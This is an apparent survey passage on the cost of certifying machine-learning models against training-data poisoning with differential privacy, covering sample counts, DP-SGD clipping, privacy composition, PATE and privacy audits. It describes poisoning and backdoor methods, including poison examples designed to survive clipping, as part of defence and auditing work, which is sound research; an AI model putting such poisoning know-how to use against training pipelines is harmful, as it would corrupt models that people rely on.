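These statistical methods come from test-time randomised smoothing, the approach that Lecuyer and colleagues used against altered test inputs. In its usual form, the defender takes one model's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

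(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

This is the same expression as in the running example, with σ in place of 1/μ and distance between images in place of the number of changed records. The estimation problem is therefore also the same, but each sample takes far less compute. It needs one forward pass, which is a single run of a trained model on one image, whereas a poisoning certificate needs a complete training run for each sample. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples per image, and Voráček describes that number, with α = 0.001, as standard practice. Nobody is likely to train 100,000 models for a certificate, so poisoning certificates are limited to the smaller sample counts in the table, where the ceiling is low.

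The comparison is less lopsided for a large test set. Test-time smoothing needs new samples for every image, so certifying 10,000 images at 100,000 samples each takes a billion forward passes. Certifying against poisoning randomizes the training instead, so the same models can vote on every image. A thousand models need ten million forward passes for those images, on top of the thousand training runs.

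### Training fewer models

Even in test-time smoothing, drawing 100,000 samples per image is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. One is to stop early. Voráček considers a defender who only wants to know whether an image is safe up to a fixed radius. Ten samples may be enough to show that it isn't, in which case the other 99,990 are unnecessary.

The defender can't recompute a Clopper-Pearson interval after each sample and stop when the result is favorable, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true value. A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval for every sample size, such that all the intervals are correct together with probability 1 − α. One of Voráček's constructions computes a new interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at sample number 2^k. These probabilities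 add up to at most α, however long the sampling continues. The intervals are wider than a single interval computed at a sample size fixed in advance, but the penalty in width grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of samples.

Certifying a single image can take far fewer than 1,000 models. To certify ten changes in the running example, the defender must show that p_A is above 0.683. If every model agrees, 19 models are enough for a defender who fixed that number beforehand, and the doubling scheme stops at 32. But if the true p_A is 0.70, it takes about 7,000 models to distinguish it from the threshold.

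Most of the saving from stopping early does not carry over to sampled models. In test-time smoothing, each image has its own samples, so sampling can stop early on easy images, which reduces the total computation. When the whole test set shares one set of models, the defender has to keep training models until the hardest image is settled or given up on. Stopping early on easy images then saves only some forward passes. The confidence sequence still lets the defender train 100 models, look at the results, and decide whether to train more. With an ordinary confidence interval, that first look would already have used up the permitted error probability.

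Voráček's other proposal applies here in full. The Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly too cautious because votes come in whole numbers, especially near unanimity. With 100 samples and α = 0.001, the bound is never wrong for any true probability above 0.933, so part of the permitted error goes unused. Voráček corrects this by drawing one random number W between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring intervals. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n), or 1 if W is below α. He proves that no valid interval for vote counts does better. In the running example, a typical W of 0.5 raises the ceiling from 23 to 24 with 50 models and from 51 to 52 with 1,000, a small gain that requires no extra training. The defender must draw W once and keep it, because redrawing it until it is favourable would invalidate the bound.

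Accepting a somewhat smaller radius saves the most work. The radius grows slowly with the number of models, so training far fewer reduces it relatively little. Going from 100,000 models to 1,000 cuts the work by 99%. The radius falls from 79 certified changes to 51 when the models are unanimous, and from 26 to 23 for an image on which 90% of them agree. Below a few hundred models, the loss is too large to justify the reduction in work. With 50 models, the radius for the same image is only 11.

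### One set of models, thousands of images

When test images share a set of models, the bound for any one image chosen in advance fails with probability at most α. Over 10,000 test images with α = 0.001, the expected number of failed bounds is at most ten, whether or not the images share models. This hardly affects a reported certified accuracy, since ten images are 0.1% of the test set.

If each image had its own samples, nearly every experiment would have about ten failures or fewer. When images share models, the failures tend to occur together. For example, if a set of 1,000 models happens to contain too few of the runs that confuse 5s with 6s, the bounds may be wrong for a whole group of similar images. Most sets would have almost no failures, and an occasional one would have hundreds.

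A defender who wants all the certificates to be correct simultaneously can divide α by the number of images. This is valid no matter how the failures depend on each other. For 10,000 images and a total error probability of 0.001, each bound can fail with probability at most one in ten million. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of α, this correction loosens it moderately when many models are trained and severely when few are.

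| Models trained | Ceiling for one image | Ceiling if all 10,000 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 12 |
| 100 | 31 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 61 |

A deployed classifier has no fixed list of images, so the defender can allow an error of α/(j(j + 1)) for the j-th image, as in a confidence sequence. With 1,000 unanimous models, the ceiling for the millionth image is still 38.

All of this assumes that nobody chose the images by looking at the models. Someone with access to the votes could search for an image on which all 1,000 models happen to agree even though the underlying probability is much lower, and the bound for that image would mean very little. The same problem arises if a defender tries several settings on one set of models and reports the best. It is safest to keep the individual votes secret and train a new set of models for the final certificates.

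## What the computing costs and how far it can be done offline and in parallel

The computing for a certificate has three parts. The defender trains n models, calculates how private the training was, and then runs the models on every input that needs a prediction:

total cost = n × (one private training run) + privacy accounting + (number of inputs) × n × (one forward pass).

The privacy accounting is the smallest part of the computation. It depends only on the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps, so the defender does it once for the whole set of models. In the running example, the defender can certify at most 51 changes with 1,000 models, and a table that covers every split of additions and removals up to that radius takes 1,377 privacy profiles. The defender can compute these before training any models, find the largest radius that a unanimous vote could give, and drop the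 setting if that radius is too small. The last step, turning votes into certificates, takes almost no time. Xie and colleagues did it in 0.04 seconds for a dataset of Twitter posts, once they had the trained models' outputs.

### What privacy adds to a training run

Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients in a batch, which a graphics processor (GPU) can compute without working out each gradient separately. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient before adding it to the sum, so it must compute at least the length of each one. The simplest method stores every gradient in full. For ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, one gradient takes 45 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and a batch of 128 takes 5.7 gigabytes. For a language model with a billion weights, each example's gradient takes 4 gigabytes.

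*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) identifies this clipping as the most computationally demanding part of DP-SGD and describes two ways to reduce the computation. Ghost clipping finds the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient itself. In a layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is the outer product of a and the error signal g that comes back from the later layers, so its length is the length of a times the length of g. One backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients, gives all the lengths, and a second computes the sum with each example's gradient scaled down as required. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra one increases the arithmetic in a step by up to two thirds. Book-keeping, a later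 technique, saves the intermediate results and needs only one backward pass, which makes private training almost as fast as ordinary training.

Ghost clipping works less well on long texts. If an example has T tokens, the squared length of its gradient is

Σ (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t), summed over all pairs of tokens s and t,

which has T² terms. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) works out the case of 4,096 tokens and a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, where ghost clipping takes four times as many operations as building the gradients outright. The paper's own method estimates each length from random projections. It needs 32 times fewer operations than building the gradients and 128 times fewer than ghost clipping. These are calculated operation counts for one part of the work, so a whole training run would speed up by much less. An estimated length can also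 be too small, and clipping then leaves the gradient longer than it should be. A certificate can use this method only if the privacy accounting allows for such errors.

Random batch sizes are a smaller problem. In the running example, batches average 128 images with a standard deviation of about 11, while computer chips run most efficiently on batches of one fixed size. Changing the sampling to produce fixed-size batches would undermine the accounting. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that Opacus, a standard library for private training, draws random batches by default, and that the reported guarantees assume this. Google faced the same problem when it privately trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (2025) explains that the software pads batches that are too small and trims those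 that are too large. The average batch held 517,989 text sequences, so sizes varied by about 0.1%, and padding made up less than 2% of the total.

Batches that large are common in private training because each step adds the same amount of noise however many examples share it. A chip that can't hold a whole batch can process it in pieces and add up the clipped gradients before updating the weights, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) reports processing batches this way with no change to the noise, the clipping or the accounting.

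### Four hundred passes per image

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, the source of the running example, fine-tunes a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, using one A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Training makes eight passes over the CIFAR-10 images and uses 50 altered views each time it draws an image. The network therefore processes about 400 views per image, or 20 million per model. Without the extra views it would process 400,000 images, so they multiply the computation by 50, far more than efficient clipping adds.

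These views are meant to make the models more accurate, which should also make them agree more often, but the proof doesn't depend on them. Training averages the gradients of an image's 50 views before clipping, so the image still contributes at most one clipping length and the privacy guarantee stays the same.

Running each model on several views of an image can be a better use of computing than training more models. Suppose the views raise agreement on some image from 85% to 90%. A thousand models with 50 views each would then certify 23 changes. Fifty thousand models with one view each would use the same number of passes but certify only 21.

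The paper gives no running times. If an A100 processes 2,000 views per second, a rate assumed only for illustration, one model takes 2.8 hours and 1,000 models take about 2,800 GPU-hours. Those GPU-hours would cost about $5,600 at $2 each and use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours at the A100's maximum power of 400 watts.

### Waiting time and total work

The paper concedes that sampling many models adds a "non-trivial computational overhead". It argues that this is still manageable in many practical settings because certification happens offline and can often run in parallel.

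Training the models in parallel shortens the defender's wait for a certificate. The runs exchange no information, so 100 GPUs finish the 1,000 models in about 28 hours and 1,000 GPUs finish them in 2.8. Adding GPUs doesn't always help, though. With 600 GPUs, the defender waits as long as with 500, because 200 of them sit idle in the second round. Beyond 1,000 GPUs, the only way to go faster is to split up the individual runs. In every case, the defender still pays for 2,800 GPU-hours and the same electricity.

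Because the runs are independent, a defender can save some money by renting discounted machines that the owner may take back at short notice, since an interruption would ruin at most one run. The defender can replace a run that a hardware fault has stopped, but not one that trained badly, because the remaining votes would then overstate how often the training procedure gives the right answer.

Xie and colleagues timed federated training on the Twitter posts, using a machine with four GPUs. One round took 6.06 seconds without privacy and 6.11 seconds with it. The difference is under 1% because their method clips one update per user instead of one gradient per example, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of DP-SGD. They identify retraining as the main computational burden of certification and recommend spreading it over several GPUs. They give no total time, but each of these models trained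 for only three rounds, or about 18 seconds, so training 1,000 of them would take around five hours on that machine.

Experiments multiply the computing required. The main plots of certified accuracy cover 23 combinations of dataset and privacy level, or 23,000 models at 1,000 per combination. Tuning the noise level also multiplies the computing, although a few dozen models per setting may be enough to narrow the choice.

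### The cost after deployment

Training can happen before deployment, but much of the remaining work can't. Because the guarantee applies to the aggregated prediction, the defender has to keep all the models and run them on each new input. Storing a thousand ResNet18 models is easy, since they take up about 45 gigabytes. Running them is more demanding because each query needs 1,000 forward passes instead of one.

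A training pass, forward and backward, takes about as much computing as three forward passes. In the running example, after about 60 million queries, prediction will therefore have used as much computing as training did. A service with a million queries a day would reach that number in two months.

The certificate for a new input also can't be computed until the input arrives, because it depends on the votes for that input. With Voráček's doubling scheme, voting can stop early. 32 unanimous votes are enough to certify ten changes, which cuts the computation for an easy query by 97%.

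If the attacker may also tamper with the test image, the defender adds random noise to the image before each vote. None of this work can be done in advance. A query still takes 1,000 forward passes with one noisy copy per model, and 100,000 with 100 copies per model. Passes through the same model are no more independent than repeated plays of one game policy.

New training data or new settings require a new set of models, so a defender who updates the data every month has to train a set twelve times a year. When the change is small, though, the defender can keep using the old models for some predictions. Suppose the defender discovers ten poisoned images, and a prediction has a certified radius of 23. Retraining without those images could not change that aggregated prediction, so the old models can still be used for it, with a radius of 13 left for other changes. If a prediction's radius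 is below ten, retraining might change it.

### Three sizes of model

Whether the amount of computing is manageable depends mostly on the size of a single run. The smallest case below is a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, which Xie and colleagues trained with privacy for single examples. Training used 50 images per step, with 25 steps for each of ten simulated users in each of three rounds.

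| Model | Examples processed per model | For 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier, Xie and colleagues | 37,500 images | 37.5 million |
| ResNet18, fine-tuned with 50 views per image | 20 million views | 20 billion |
| VaultGemma, trained from scratch | 52 billion sequences | 52 trillion |

The thousand digit classifiers together process fewer images than two of the ResNet18 models, and each pass through the smaller network takes less compute. A single good GPU is enough to certify the digit classifier. Certifying the ResNet18 needs a small cluster or more time, but a university group or a company could afford it.

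Each VaultGemma training sequence holds 1,024 tokens, so one training run processed about 53 trillion tokens. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, a model of this size would train on 20 billion. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 1,000 times as many as all 1,000 ResNet18 models together would take.

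Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 of its own AI chips. At the chips' peak speed, roughly 900 trillion operations per second each, the run would take about two days, and real runs are slower. Training a thousand such models on the same chips would take more than five years, and training them all at once would require about two million chips. Storing the trained models would be affordable, since they would fill two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, but the service would have to run all 1,000 for every token it generates.

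The certificate would also be very small if it relied on the published guarantee, an ε of 2 for each sequence. When all 1,000 models agree, Xie and colleagues' formula covers just one added or removed sequence. The full privacy profile would probably give a better result, but nobody is likely to train the models to test this.

Fine-tuning a language model privately is far more realistic. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a complete workflow for Google's Gemma models, using the same software used to train VaultGemma. However, a certificate for a fine-tuned model covers only the fine-tuning data. It doesn't protect against poisoning in the original training text, just as the ResNet18 certificates don't protect against poisoned images in ImageNet.

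### Making each model cheaper

Retraining only the last layer saves the most computation. In a ResNet18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 weights out of about 11 million. The defender runs 50 views of every training image through the frozen layers once, which takes 2.5 million forward passes, and stores the results. The defender can then train all 1,000 models on these stored results, whereas full fine-tuning needs 20 billion passes through the whole network.

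Prediction then also takes little compute. A query needs one pass through the shared layers and the 1,000 last layers. The last layers add less than 1% to the arithmetic at the network's usual image size, and together they fit into about 20 megabytes.

The guarantee holds as long as the frozen layers don't depend on the data that the certificate covers. If the defender had trained them on the same images without privacy, a poisoned image could influence every vote through the shared layers. The frozen layers could also suit the new task badly, which would make the votes less decisive and shrink the radii.

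Liu and colleagues suggest training each model on a subset of the data when the dataset is large. In the running example, training on a random half of the images would halve the number of steps. The defender still gets a guarantee, but has to recalculate it because each image in the smaller dataset is twice as likely to enter a batch. If the defender assumes that every changed record is in every subset, the radius at a top probability of 0.9 is only about 18, down from 26.

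Drawing a fresh random subset for each model allows a better calculation, because a changed record then has only a 50% chance of being used in a given run. The radius is about 37 if the top probability stays at 0.9. However, four passes over all the images would take the same amount of computing and give about the same radius, while letting each model train on all the data. Subsets are more useful when even one pass over the full data takes too much computing.

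The confidence bound requires independent draws from the training procedure. Saving 1,000 checkpoints from one long run does not provide them, nor does sharing the first half of training and repeating only the second.

Any processing that doesn't use the training data again preserves differential privacy, so a defender can safely compress the finished models. Rounding each model's weights to 8 bits cuts the storage to a quarter. The defender can also train a smaller copy of each model on public images. Either way, the compressed models have to cast the votes that go into the certificate.

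Distilling the whole vote into one model would save the most computation at prediction time. The defender labels a set of public images with the aggregated predictions and trains a single student on those labels. This generally loses the guarantee, because the student can answer differently from the vote and no certificate covers its mistakes.

The one exception is when every label has a certified radius of at least R. Clean data would then have produced the same labels, so the student would have learned from exactly the same examples and is safe against R changes on every input, provided the attacker can't touch the public images either. But a single label with a radius below R breaks this argument. Dropping the doubtful images doesn't repair it, because poisoning can affect which images look doubtful.

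## How training many models uses up the privacy it relies on

The models behind a certificate are all trained on the same data, so the total privacy loss rises with each model. Xie and colleagues point out that this creates a conflict. Training a single model keeps the privacy loss at the ε of one run but gives the defender only one vote. At α = 0.001, one vote for a class proves only that its probability is at least 0.001.

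The privacy lost by training many models matters only when the training data is sensitive. The CIFAR-10 photographs are already public, so nobody loses any privacy if a defender trains a thousand models on them. But a hospital that trains on patients' scans has to add up the privacy loss from every model it trains.

### Adding up a thousand runs

In the running example, one training run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001. The simplest rule adds up the ε and δ of every run, so training 1,000 models has a total ε of about 150 and a total δ of 0.01. An ε of 150 gives no practical privacy guarantee, since e^150 has 66 digits. In one of Xie and colleagues' CIFAR settings, each run has a δ of 0.0029 for each user, so 1,000 runs add up to a δ of 2.9, and a δ of 1 or more gives no guarantee at all.

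Adding up the privacy losses of separate runs assumes that every run gives an observer the strongest possible evidence about a record. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows how rarely this happens when k numbers are published with a common kind of random noise. The total loss reaches the sum of the k maximum losses only if all k noise terms are positive, which happens with probability 2^(−k).

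For Gaussian noise, Steinke derives an exact result. The shift μ grows with the square root of the number of runs, just as it does with the number of steps in one run, so n runs have a total shift of

μ · √n.

With μ at about 0.048, the total shift for 1,000 models is about 1.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.1 at δ = 0.00001. The figures below are new calculations for the running example, not published results. The last column gives the best possible success rate for an observer who sees every noisy update and guesses whether a record was in the data, when the record is equally likely to be in or out.

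| Models trained | Total shift | ε by simple addition | ε by Gaussian composition | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 15 | 1.9 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 150 | 7.1 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 1,500 | 31 | 99% |

A success rate of 77% is an average over lucky and unlucky runs, so it understates the risk in the unlucky ones. In those cases, an ε of 7.1 allows the odds that a record was in the data to rise by a factor of about 1,200, compared with 1.16 for one model.

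*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes a shift of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. On that scale, the defender can train about 110 models before passing 0.5 and about 440 before passing 1. However, the paper compares datasets in which one record replaces another, which can double the shift. Under that definition, training 1,000 models gives a shift of about 3.

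### Why the certificate keeps its strength

None of this reduces the certified radius. The proof relies only on the privacy guarantee of one training run, which limits how far poisoning can move the probability that the run predicts class A. The thousand models are used only to estimate that probability, much as repeated tosses are used to estimate a coin's bias. A poisoned record can influence every run, but it moves the probability in each by at most 1.9 percentage points, so the average can't move by more than that either.

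The extra runs help someone looking for traces of a record. Each run has different noise but includes the same record, so averaging over many models removes much of the noise and leaves the record's influence.

More noise in each run helps with both problems. Raising σ from 3 to 9 reduces the total shift for 1,000 models to about 0.5. It also triples the certified radius if the class probabilities stay the same. They will probably change, but the top probability in the two-class example could fall from 0.9 to about 0.66 before the radius dropped below the original 26.

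### Keeping the models and answering with votes

How much privacy people lose depends on what the defender releases. If the defender publishes all 1,000 models, anyone can recount the votes and check the certificates, but the people in the data suffer the full privacy loss from all of the models. Publishing the models also exposes the individual votes, so the certificates are safe only for images chosen before then.

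Alternatively, a trusted party that already has the data, such as the hospital, can keep the models and return only the winning class. Processing private models can't make them less private, so the total shift stays at or below 1.5 however many questions people ask.

A single answer usually reveals far less than the whole set of models. If a prediction has a certified radius of at least 1, removing any one record would leave the aggregated prediction unchanged, so the answer reveals almost nothing about that record. But an answer about a borderline image can reveal nearly as much as the whole set. Suppose two classes are exactly tied without a certain record, and the record raises the probability of one class to 51.9%. The expected vote for that class rises from 500 to 519, with a standard deviation of only about 16, so it wins about 88% of the time instead of half. Refusing to answer borderline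 questions doesn't fully solve this, because the refusal also depends on the data.

### Noisy votes

PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) protects the models' answers instead of the models themselves. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), Papernot, Abadi and colleagues split the sensitive data into disjoint parts and trained an ordinary model, a "teacher", on each. The teachers then vote on each answer. Each record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote, and adding a little random noise to the vote counts can hide that change.

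Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. In an experiment on photographs of house numbers, each answer had an ε of 0.1. For 1,000 answers, a standard composition theorem gives a total ε of about 26. A finer analysis, which counts less privacy loss when the teachers agree, gives 8.19. The team therefore stopped after a fixed number of answers and used them to label public images for training a student model. The public can then query the student without limit and with no further privacy loss for the people in the data.

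In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), Papernot, Song and colleagues switched to Gaussian noise and withheld answers when the teachers disagreed. On the same house numbers, they got 3,098 answers with an ε of 4.96, and the student's accuracy rose from 90.7% to 91.6%. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) describes a related method in which the privacy loss comes mainly from hard questions.

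A defender can't simply add PATE's noise to the votes behind a DP-SGD certificate. That noise is large enough to hide one vote, but here every record reaches all 1,000 models and could in principle change every vote. Noise with a standard deviation of 160 votes would cut a single borderline answer's shift from 1.2 to about 0.12, but someone who could repeat the question would average that noise away. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) demonstrates an attack that recovers PATE's vote counts from its noisy answers. The counts may also reveal sensitive facts about the person in the query, such as race or religion.

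*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020) reports that private training is often the better choice for a service that answers many questions. The privacy loss from private training stops growing when training ends. Noisy voting suits services that answer few questions, and it is an especially bad fit for text generation because each token is a separate answer. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that, in one such system with a fixed total privacy budget, the share for each token shrinks as the text gets longer.

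*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) answers far more questions by changing the definition of privacy. It measures how much a model's answers vary across random subsets of a data pool and matches the noise to that variation. On CIFAR-10, the system can answer a million questions at 87.79% accuracy, while an observer guessing whether a record was in the training set would be right at most 51.08% of the time. This guarantee applies to random subsets of a given pool, but a certificate has to cover datasets containing records that an attacker invented, so it still needs differential privacy.

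### Releasing a single model

The defender can also release one model and use the others only to compute certificates. If nothing else is disclosed, the privacy loss for the people in the data is that of a single run, an ε of 0.15. Each query takes one forward pass instead of 1,000.

But the certificates apply to the vote, and the released model may disagree with it. The defender can prove only a lower bound on the probability that it agrees. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models assign an image to class A, giving a lower bound of 0.867 on the probability of A and a certified radius of 23. All these models learned from the data in hand, including any poison in it, so another model trained the same way on the same data has at least an 86.7% chance of predicting A. If at most 23 records differ from the clean data, the vote on clean data would also have been A. The released model therefore gives the clean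 answer with a probability of at least 86.7%, apart from the small chance α that the confidence bound is wrong.

The guarantee is weaker if the attack comes after the measurement. For example, a defender might certify a clean dataset today and retrain next month, after strangers have contributed records. If p_low is the lower bound measured on the clean data, the probability that a new model predicts A after k changes is at least

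Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − kμ).

For the same image, this falls to 74% after 10 changes and 56% after 20. If the original vote was unanimous, it is still 98% after 10 changes and 93% after 20.

Xie and colleagues' bound on a score also applies here because the score is an average over training runs. If the score is test accuracy, the bound limits how much poisoning can lower the expected accuracy of a single released model.

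These probabilities describe a training run that happens only once. If the released model misclassifies an image, it does so every time, for every user. Among 10,000 images with a lower bound of 86.7%, the expected number on which its prediction differs from the vote could be as high as 1,330, and an attacker with a copy of the model can search for them. The defender also has to choose which model to release without looking at the results. Picking the most accurate of the 1,000 models would invalidate the 86.7% bound, and because the choice would depend on all the runs, the ε of one run would no longer bound the privacy loss.

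### What a published certificate reveals

Publishing the certificates also weakens privacy, because they depend on the votes of all 1,000 models. The basic guarantee for releasing one model with its certificates is therefore a total shift of 1.5 and an ε of 7.1, even if the other models stay secret.

The vote counts can reveal a substantial part of this. For an image with a top probability of 0.9, one record can move the expected count by about eight votes, and the count's standard deviation is 9.5. Publishing only the certified radius hides some of this, but one record can still push the count across the boundary between two radii. These are worst cases, and most records would probably move the count much less.

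PATE's accounting has a similar problem. In the 2018 version, the computed privacy loss depends on how much the teachers agree, and therefore on the private data. Papernot and colleagues added noise to that figure before publishing it, which raised the reported loss by less than half. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) also notes that a privacy parameter computed this way may release private information. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) used certificates that cover changes to the test input, and compared their average radii for images inside and outside the training set to study how models leak membership.

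A defender who needs certificates only for internal decisions can avoid this privacy loss by keeping them secret. If the certificates must be published, the defender can reduce the loss by training fewer models. Training 100 models instead of 1,000 lowers the total ε from 7.1 to 1.9, but it also shrinks the radius, for example from 51 to 31 for a unanimous vote.

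## The cost of checking that training was as private as stated

Every certified radius so far relies on an ε or a μ that the defender calculated from the intended training settings. If the code departs from those settings, the certificate is wrong, and the error is hard to detect from the trained models. Code that adds too little noise usually produces more accurate models that agree more often, so the bug raises the calculated radius while lowering the true one. In the running example, if the noise were half as large as intended and the class probabilities stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, the true radius would be about 13 instead of 26.

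### Guessing which models saw an example

A privacy audit tests the code by attacking it. The auditor picks an easily recognisable example, called a canary, and trains many models on the data with the canary and many without it. The auditor then guesses which models had the canary, usually from how well each one fits it. Let FP be the share of models without the canary that the auditor wrongly flags, and FN the share of models with it that the auditor misses. Differential privacy limits how small these error rates can be, so

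ε ≥ max { log[(1 − δ − FP)/FN], log[(1 − δ − FN)/FP] }.

This is the certificate's inequality in reverse: the auditor measures what one record did and works out the smallest ε that would allow it.

Since the number of runs is finite, the auditor replaces FP and FN with upper confidence bounds, usually Clopper-Pearson ones. This can greatly reduce the audit's lower bound on ε. In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models with a proven ε of 4. In 1,000 trials, they correctly flagged 1.7% of the models that had the canary and wrongly flagged 0.2% of those that didn't. The ratio of those rates suggests an ε of at least 2.1, but the confidence bounds reduce it to 0.31. This set of experiments covered three datasets and took 3,000 GPU-hours.

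The number of runs also limits what a perfect attack can show. Suppose the auditor trains n models per side, makes no errors, and splits a 5% chance of being wrong equally between the two rates. The upper bound on each rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 1,000 models per side that is 0.00368, and the formula gives

log(0.99632/0.00368) ≈ 5.60.

Allowing a 5% chance of error for each rate would give an ε of 5.81, but the combined confidence could be as low as about 90%. Showing an ε one unit higher takes about 2.7 times as many models, so an ε of 8 takes about 11,000 models per side and an ε of 10 takes about 81,000.

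The running example has the opposite problem, because its ε is only 0.15. Even the best possible attack would flag models with the canary 1.9 percentage points more often than models without it. With 1,000 models of each kind, chance moves that difference by about 2.2 points. The defender could use the certificate's own models as the ones without the canary, but training the ones with it would take another 2,800 GPU-hours, and the comparison would show almost nothing.

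### Stronger attacks

Ma, Zhu and Hsu proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) instead used poisoning to test differential privacy. They planted between one and eight copies of a poisoned example, trained 500 models on each dataset, and divided the resulting bound by the number of copies. An ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of an image, worked poorly because clipping weakens it, so they designed an example that pushes the model in the direction where the clean data vary least. For a small network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4, this attack gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an earlier method.

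A gap that large could mean the proven ε is too high or the attack is too weak. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues compared six attackers in a 2021 paper. The weakest saw only the finished model's outputs. The strongest chose the whole dataset, inserted gradients directly and saw every update. Its lower bound matched the proven ε, so better accounting can't shrink ε further without new assumptions about the attacker.

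Certificates concern only the finished models, so it would suit them to assume that the attacker never sees the updates. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found that hiding the updates helps less than the early audits suggested. They chose the worst starting weights they could find and looked only at the finished models. With a proven ε of 10, they got lower bounds of 6.48 on handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. A proof for the defender's particular starting weights might do better, but one that covers all starting weights can't halve ε on the digits. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) calls the audit literature "surprisingly pessimistic" on this point, because lower bounds come within about 30% of the proven ε under many assumptions about the attacker.

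Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, cut the number of training runs needed for an audit from thousands to two. Their auditor sees every update and plants a canary, a gradient that is zero in all coordinates but one. At each step, the auditor takes one measurement with the canary and one without it. Because the noise is Gaussian, the auditor can use common outcomes to infer the rare ones that determine ε. In one comparison, 1,000 measurements gave a tight result where the general formula needed 100 million.

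For the running example, this kind of audit takes little compute and is much more informative. If the auditor puts the canary in every batch, the canary shifts each measurement by a third of a standard deviation. With 3,125 steps, the auditor can estimate that shift to within about 0.05, enough to detect noise that is a fifth too small. Noise that is only 5% too small would usually go undetected, but it would lower the radius only from 26 to 25.

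### Bugs that audits have found

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited published code for a variant of DP-SGD that reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in its corner. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the extra digit and 174 of those trained without it. The true ε was therefore above 2.79, with a chance of error below one in ten billion.

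The code had mistakenly divided the noise by the batch size of 4,096, which it had already accounted for when it clipped the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier private-training programs with very similar errors. Correcting the noise made the models much less accurate, so part of their impressive accuracy had come from the bug. A poisoning certificate would also have failed. With class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives a radius of 5 at the claimed ε and 0 at an ε of 2.79.

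The full audit took more than 250,000 models and 400 GPU-hours, although 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend checking that the gradient for a whole batch is no longer than the batch size times the most that one example is supposed to contribute. This check needs no extra models, and the faulty code failed it.

Nasr and colleagues (2023) planted bugs in code with a claimed ε of 1.27 per step. One version clipped the gradients after averaging them instead of before, and the audit put its ε above 35. Another drew its noise from only 100 possible random seeds. That case was contrived, but an official example for Google's JAX software had reused a seed in a similar way. The audit also caught noise that was slightly too small, with a true ε of 1.57, whereas earlier methods missed such an error even at a true ε of 2.17.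 The audit would probably miss a mistake in how the code draws its batches, even though the certificate also depends on that sampling.

More recent audits have found errors in widely available software. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a synthetic data generator that used twice its reported ε for some columns. In the running example, an ε of 0.30 instead of 0.15 would cut the radius given by Xie and colleagues' formula from 7 to 3.

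### Many canaries in a single run

Even two extra runs are expensive for a large model, and watching every update means building the audit into the training code. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get their evidence from many canaries in one run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and guesses the coin flips. The auditor can skip the doubtful ones. If δ is zero, the number of correct guesses out of r is no higher, in the statistical sense, than a draw from

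Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)).

With an ε of 4, for example, the auditor should get at most 98.2% of guesses right on average. If the auditor's success rate exceeds this by more than chance can explain, the true ε is larger than 4.

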